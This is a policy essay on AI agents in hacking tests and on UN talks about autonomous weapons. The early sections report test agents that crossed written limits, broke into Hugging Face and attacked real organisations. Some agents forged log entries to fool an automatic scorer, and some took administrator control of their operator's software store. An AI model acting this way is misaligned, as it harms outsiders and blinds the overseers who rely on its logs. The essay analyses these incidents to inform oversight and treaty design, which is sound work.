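OpenAI had some warning on 4 July, when heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in the same internal software store. The company investigated, paused some tests and wiped the store's messages. It approved a restart on 7 July, and a new message board was running the next evening.

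The agents first got into Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July. At about 01:30 the next morning, a large share of them stopped at the same time, including all eleven main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but think an outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. By then the agents had copied private database records and code. OpenAI was running the agents and could presumably have ended the test at any moment, but someone had to notice the attack first.

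Investigators would normally check the logs to learn what an agent had done. In this case, about 7% of the agents' records contained forged entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. All the forgeries the researchers found were small experiments aimed at fooling the automatic scorer rather than people. Even so, an army that relies on logs to hold someone responsible would have to store them where the agent can't alter them.

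The inquiry's three researchers had only six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of this material, although about 5% of the agents under investigation ran on that same model. The other 95% ran on an experimental OpenAI model that the researchers couldn't question. OpenAI chose the dates and could redact the report, though the researchers say it made no undisclosed redactions that were important to their conclusions.

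The 700 agents had nearly the same training, read the same messages and encouraged one another, so they do not count as 700 separate failures, and the episode gives no failure rate for an agent working alone. OpenAI had also turned off safeguards that would probably have blocked many of the attackers' actions, and it had scored the agents on a task that many could not complete honestly. A military agent would have different instructions and, one hopes, closer monitoring.

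But two of those conditions would be hard for an army to avoid. It would have to switch off the safeguards against hacking, because hacking is the agent's job. Some missions would also turn out to be impossible under their rules. For instance, an agent might be allowed to enter an airfield's fuel computer only through the airfield's own network, then find that the two aren't connected. A good officer would report back at that point, but the agents in July mostly looked for another way in. The incident shows at least that an agent can understand a written limit and cross it even while noting that it is doing so.

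### Missing limits and mistaken ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents working on a hacking exercise took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that the institute found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which says the attempts failed and the institute knows of no real-world harm.

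Anthropic has examined four earlier incidents in which Claude was also doing a hacking exercise. The three sets of tests went wrong for different reasons.

| Test | What the agents had been told | What was wrong with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To use one specified flaw in one program | Agents understood it and ignored it |
| AISI | To solve a hacking challenge, with internet access | Nobody had spelled out what they must not do on the internet |
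| Anthropic | That they were in a simulation without internet access | It was false, because a faulty setup had connected them to the internet |

According to Out-Law, a legal news service, the institute thought the missing prohibition was one of five factors that might have contributed. A soldier on an exercise wouldn't need a written order not to attack a passing stranger. If an AI agent does need one, someone has to anticipate everyone it must not attack, and the OpenAI case suggests that even a written order may not be enough.

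Anthropic's incidents are closer to an intelligence failure. An agent that believes it is in a simulation because it was told so can attack a real company without meaning to exceed its orders. The military equivalent would be a target list that includes a former enemy headquarters that is now a clinic. Better obedience would not prevent an attack on the clinic. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million test records for similar cases and found none as serious, so this kind of accident seems rare, at least in its own tests.

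In the British figures, agents acted against an outsider in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If a unit launched 20 agents with that rate, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would act against an outsider would be 1 − (112/122)²⁰, or roughly 82%. The true figure for any given mission could be far lower or higher, because the 8% combines several models and the institute deliberately made its test conditions permissive. Even so, the estimate is a reason for caution about approving many agents at once.

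### What an agent can do for $168

These agents strayed from their orders while attempting difficult tasks, and the range of tasks they can do has grown quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, according to AISI.

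By December the institute had built a much harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run was $168, which may well be less than it would cost to pay someone to supervise the run.

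The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. Nobody was defending the network, and a real defender might have spotted the intruder and cut it off, so the result doesn't show that the models could get into any company for $168.

OpenAI's highest category of cyber risk includes models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets "given only a high level desired goal". People worry about delegating to military agents in almost exactly this way.

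Zero Energy measured whether the models could reach a goal. The simulation had no bystanders, so it was a poor test of whether the models would leave bystanders alone. AISI had addressed that question in September, when it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through a supplier or software that the target trusts. NotPetya got into Ukrainian companies this way and spread through them to much of the world.

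A more capable agent may break more rules without being more inclined to, because it can find forbidden ways to reach a goal that a weaker agent could not have managed. A clean record from last year's model is therefore poor evidence about its replacement, since the older model may have stayed out of a supplier's systems only because it couldn't break in.

### Defending a network without waiting for approval

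The argument for automatic defence is strongest against attacks as fast as NotPetya. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that the worm took 45 seconds to bring down the network of a large Ukrainian bank. No duty officer could have read an alert, understood it and approved a response in that time. At Maersk, staff needed more than two hours to disconnect the company's global network, and by then much of it could not be saved.

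Software could have cut the connections within seconds, but it would sometimes cut them when there was no attack. Suppose a shutdown costs a company $1 million in lost business and prevents $150 million of damage during a real attack. Automatic shutdown is worthwhile on average if more than one alarm in 150 is real. If the shutdown also closes ports and costs $30 million, more than one alarm in five has to be real. At a hospital, or at an air-defence headquarters during a raid, shutting down on a false alarm could kill people. An enemy who learned what triggers the shutdown could also set it off deliberately just before an air raid.

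The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face moved more slowly than NotPetya. More than 11 hours passed between their first successful intrusion and the point at which they could run their own programs there, and they kept some access for almost two more days. A person had ample time to approve a response, but seeing what was going on was harder. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* lists two related reports, one on a post-mortem that pointed to poor visibility of AI agents and another on how Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a Chinese AI model, in its defence. AI that helps people notice and understand an intrusion gives defenders much of the benefit of speed, even if the AI has no authority to act.

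Much defensive work also happens before an attack. After the April test, the institute recommended regular software updates, strict access controls and thorough logging, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. An agent can help find the machines that need updating, and a person can approve the changes without rushing.

A defensive agent's mistakes may be unacceptable to its owner even if they harm only the owner's property. OpenAI's agents took administrator control of the company's own software store in June, before they attacked anyone else, and again in July, after they had done so. A defensive agent usually needs broad access to the network it protects, so one that strays from its orders could disable the controls meant to restrain it or disconnect the people trying to stop it.

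Tests in artificial networks may not reveal such problems. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by Britain's science ministry (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), acknowledges that these tests give only a limited understanding. It describes a programme to try advanced models in the government's own cyber defence.

Software with fixed rules can do much of the urgent, reversible work, such as cutting off an infected machine, without an agent that makes its own plans. If an agent does the work, its owner can let it isolate machines immediately but not change its own permissions, erase its logs or access anyone else's network. Technical barriers would have to enforce those limits, because written instructions were not enough to restrain the agents in July.

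## Whether a treaty could secure human control

A treaty gives written instructions to governments, which can carry them out by buying different weapons, training crews and punishing officers who disobey. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. They have agreed on principles and parts of a draft, but not on any binding rule.

### From 2013 to the rolling text

Members of the CCW took up the subject in 2013, when they asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal expert group first met in 2017, and in 2019 the members endorsed 11 guiding principles. Under the principles, the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principles do not specify what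 a person has to know or do before an attack.

In 2023 the members told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". Diplomats use "instrument" for any kind of agreement, so the group could write the contents without deciding whether they would be binding. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that he revised during the talks. He told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the group had spent 30 days on it in formal meetings over three years, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript.

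The text's main standard was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgement", the word the United States prefers, with "control", the word campaigners prefer, and "context-appropriate" leaves open how much of either a weapon needs. In September 2025 delegates were still debating what the standard meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details* (2025). In March 2026 several states wanted it to apply throughout a weapon's life. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that the United States rejected fixed thresholds that could constrain its operations.

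### What the draft required, and what survived September

The draft of July 2026 kept the earlier ban on using weapons with unpredictable effects and required users of the others to keep human judgement and control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) picked out four measures that gave this standard some content:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether an attack is lawful and ethical
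- limits on scale, type of target, time, area and number of engagements
- assurance that only a person can change the targets or the mission
- a way to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

The Chasiv Yar drones, as their maker describes them, would have failed the last of these, because nobody could reach them after launch. The draft would also have required armies to test weapons in realistic and varied conditions. It was already weaker than the December 2025 version, which had allowed autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature. The ICRC asked for that rule back, along with a ban on weapons that target people. It argued that such weapons would otherwise spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

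On 3 September, the day before the group had to finish, in den Bosch circulated a shorter text. He had deleted one paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing among other things. In the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" in that paragraph because it sounded like treaty language, but that "should" might have made existing duties look optional. He also changed a duty to ensure that people understand a weapon into a duty to ensure that they are able to understand it. Switzerland called the shorter text the minimum basis for going further and warned against more deletions.

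American and Russian negotiators then also removed provisions on ethics and oversight, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report based on three sources and documents from the talks. Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article that draws on the official papers, the report keeps the chain of command and the limits on scale, targets, time and area. It calls for a way to stop the weapon where feasible and for measures against automation bias. It omits the widely supported ban on unpredictable weapons. France listed other gaps, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits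 on a weapon's ability to change its own mission.

The word "human" also changed position in the phrase. Human Rights Watch had urged the group to attach it to both "judgment" and "control", but the American delegate described the agreed wording as "control and human judgment". A government could read that as allowing software to exercise the control. Türkiye said for the record that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control, according to another United Nations transcript.

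The report's definition excludes weapons when the people planning or carrying out an attack determine both the specific target and the timing. The drones sent after a scattered tank formation would arguably still fall under it, because software would determine when to strike each tank.

### The review conference

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. They had to decide what the expert group would do next, and argued mostly about whether it should negotiate a protocol, a separate treaty attached to the CCW that binds only the states that accept it.

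| Proposal | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| A third proposal in the conference papers | A protocol | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
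| The decision | An instrument whose legal status is undecided | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), early in the week a clear majority backed the proposal for a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. Stop Killer Robots published a figure of 98 states at mid-week, which, according to the legal news service Jurist, includes states merely open to negotiating a binding agreement. In October, a group of 50 states that included France, Germany and Italy, but not Britain, had called for a strict negotiating mandate. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays The Guardian, lists Russia, the United States and Israel among those working against a timetable.

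Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026) had already reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU* that diplomats expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

Løvold describes how the proposal for 2028 then grew weaker. By Thursday evening its main terms were in square brackets, which mark words that somebody disputes, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon the text referred to a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone in the room could explain. Overnight this became a plain "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements".

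At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the majority offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 the text had dropped both and used "elaborate" in place of "negotiate". The conference ended just before 5 a.m., according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

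The talks were private, the final document names no objector, and Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. But The Guardian also reported that Russian objections decided the outcome, and Russia's statements make the account plausible. Delegates told one another that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind, which may have been a bargaining tactic but had the same effect either way.

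The verb "elaborate" in this mandate does not commit anyone to a treaty, although in ordinary English people who elaborate an agreement together are negotiating it. The group will examine how existing law applies, which measures would help states follow it, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. It will then recommend whether the members should adopt the result as a binding protocol.

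Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the decision a "significant step forward". The new mandate does go further than the old one, because it covers the instrument itself and not only its elements. But the group must adopt its report by consensus, and the annual meeting in 2028 normally decides by consensus too, so any of the 128 members can stop a protocol at either stage. Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

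### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it still believes existing law is enough and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and it saw "big advantages" in the weapons, which it thinks could reduce harm.

The United States makes a more practical argument. In a working paper of 4 November, it repeated that autonomy can protect civilians and said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It argued that governments could revise a non-binding document as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. In September its delegate had asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new review.

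The advantage in speed is smaller than it sounds. The United States proposed to finish a first version by the end of 2029, two years after the date by which the seven states wanted a draft protocol. Ratification would add a delay (the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers took almost three years to come into force), but governments can follow a draft before it binds them. The argument about revision is stronger, because a treaty written in 2017 would probably have included little about language models that plan attacks, and amending a treaty by consensus is slow.

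Supporters of a treaty agree that existing law applies to these weapons, but they complain that governments apply it differently. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Where lawyers disagree, for instance on whether an attacker may aim at a class of targets, an army can choose the interpretation that suits it. Some supporters also want bans that go beyond existing law, such as a ban on weapons that target people, for the moral reasons discussed earlier.

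If existing law already ruled out the worst uses, a treaty saying so should add few restrictions for law-abiding armies. Russia's resistance to the words "prohibitions and restrictions" suggests that it expects significant ones. Opponents of a treaty can answer that broad wording might also cover useful weapons, as some of the definitions nearly did with ordinary homing missiles. That risk is a reason to draft carefully, which is hard in a group that is not allowed to negotiate.

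### Checking software and the people who use it

The usual objection to a treaty is that nobody could verify it. If an army loaded forbidden software on 200 of its 5,000 drones, inspectors who checked the code on 50 drones at random would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one violation. But few armies would let foreigners read their code, and an army could load the forbidden software the day after the inspectors left.

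This is a serious objection to a ban on possessing such software, but it matters less for a rule on use, because investigators can examine particular attacks afterwards. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors. A treaty could require armies to keep the launch and strike records described earlier and to make them hard to forge. For example, an army could deposit a digital fingerprint of each software version with a neutral body before using that version. The fingerprint would reveal nothing useful about the code, but it would not match if the army later gave investigators a doctored version. However, it would not prove which version a particular drone was running, and a government with something to hide could refuse to hand over anything.

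Reviews before deployment are another partial answer. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires member states to determine whether a new weapon would be lawful. But each state judges its own weapons, usually in secret, and the group could not agree on when a modified weapon needs a new review.

One machine can also have several modes, which makes a ban on a whole class of weapons hard to apply, as the Altius drone showed. Rules on use avoid this problem. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons lets armies own firebombs but forbids dropping them from aircraft on targets among concentrations of civilians. Similarly, a treaty could let a drone search for radars by itself in a desert but forbid it to do so in a town. But under such a treaty, an army could store thousands of drones with an illegal mode and switch it on in the first week of a war.

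Rivals may also stay out or cheat. 日本時事新聞 notes that North Korea and Russia oppose negotiations and China has abstained, and argues that a protocol without them would restrict Japan but not these neighbours. A narrow treaty like the one the ICRC wants would reduce the disadvantage to members, but they would still give up a useful capability, because much of the fighting in Ukraine is against infantry.

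Past treaties have influenced some states that never joined them. The United States stayed outside the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty but barely used anti-personnel mines in the three decades after 1991. The treaty was only part of the reason, since the country had stopped exporting the mines in 1992, when the campaign against them was just beginning. Restraint weakened under threat. The United States agreed to supply such mines to Ukraine in 2024, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the treaty, citing the danger from Russia.

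Supporters of a treaty often point to blinding lasers, which governments banned in a 1995 protocol before any army had used them in war. The protocol had 111 members by May 2026, including the United States, Russia and China. But armies had other ways to disable enemy soldiers and lost little by giving up those lasers. A drone that can find its target after jammers cut its link to its operator is much more useful, so governments will find it harder to give up.

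The CCW talks also leave out most cyber operations, such as an AI agent wiping a hospital's records. A government could sign a weapons treaty and still delegate harmful cyber attacks to AI agents, which is a reason to regulate cyber operations as well as drones. The UN has discussed states' conduct in cyberspace separately. Its working group adopted a final report in July 2025 that prepared the way for a permanent forum, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* (2025).

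### The routes that remain open

Governments that want binding rules can keep trying in the CCW or take the subject elsewhere.

| Route | How states would decide | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CCW expert group | Consensus among 128 members | The main military powers take part | One state can block a protocol |
| A conference under Article 8 of the CCW | A majority of members can call it, but adopting a protocol would probably still take consensus | Negotiations could start despite Russia | The veto returns at the end |
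| The UN General Assembly | Majority vote | Every UN member can take part | Opponents can refuse to join |
| A treaty among willing states | Rules that the participants choose | A strong text, perhaps quickly | The main developers may be absent |

In September, Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of members call a conference. A majority is 65, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 members in August that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. But the number willing to force a conference on Russia and the United States could be well below 65.

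In the latest General Assembly vote, on 29 October 2026, the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. A year earlier, a milder resolution, which referred to completing the draft "with a view to future negotiation", received 156 votes in favour in the committee, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). Support for a treaty is weaker than these votes suggest, because resolutions are not binding and states give up very little by voting for them.

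The Assembly can adopt a treaty itself, as well as appeal to the CCW. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference, and days later the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. Russia has never joined, and the United States signed but did not ratify. China abstained from the vote but joined in 2020, so a state that abstains may still join later.

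Willing states could also write a treaty by themselves, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Løvold thinks supporters now have to look outside the CCW. But South Africa, a supporter that wanted a negotiating mandate, warned in September against moving the subject to other forums. Russia called that prospect "counterproductive", which suggests that it would rather keep the talks where it has a veto.

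Governments may be able to have both a modest treaty that the main military powers accept and a stricter one that those powers reject. In 1996 the CCW's members agreed by consensus on modest rules for landmines, such as limits on where armies may lay them and how long some may stay active. A year later a group of states banned anti-personnel mines outright. The United States, Russia, China and India never accepted the ban, but all four are bound by the 1996 rules. With autonomous weapons, the main military powers could similarly accept limits on where and for how long the weapons operate, while a larger group of states also gives up weapons that target people. The expert group meets again on 1 March 2027, and nothing in its mandate prevents other governments from starting work on a stricter text before then.
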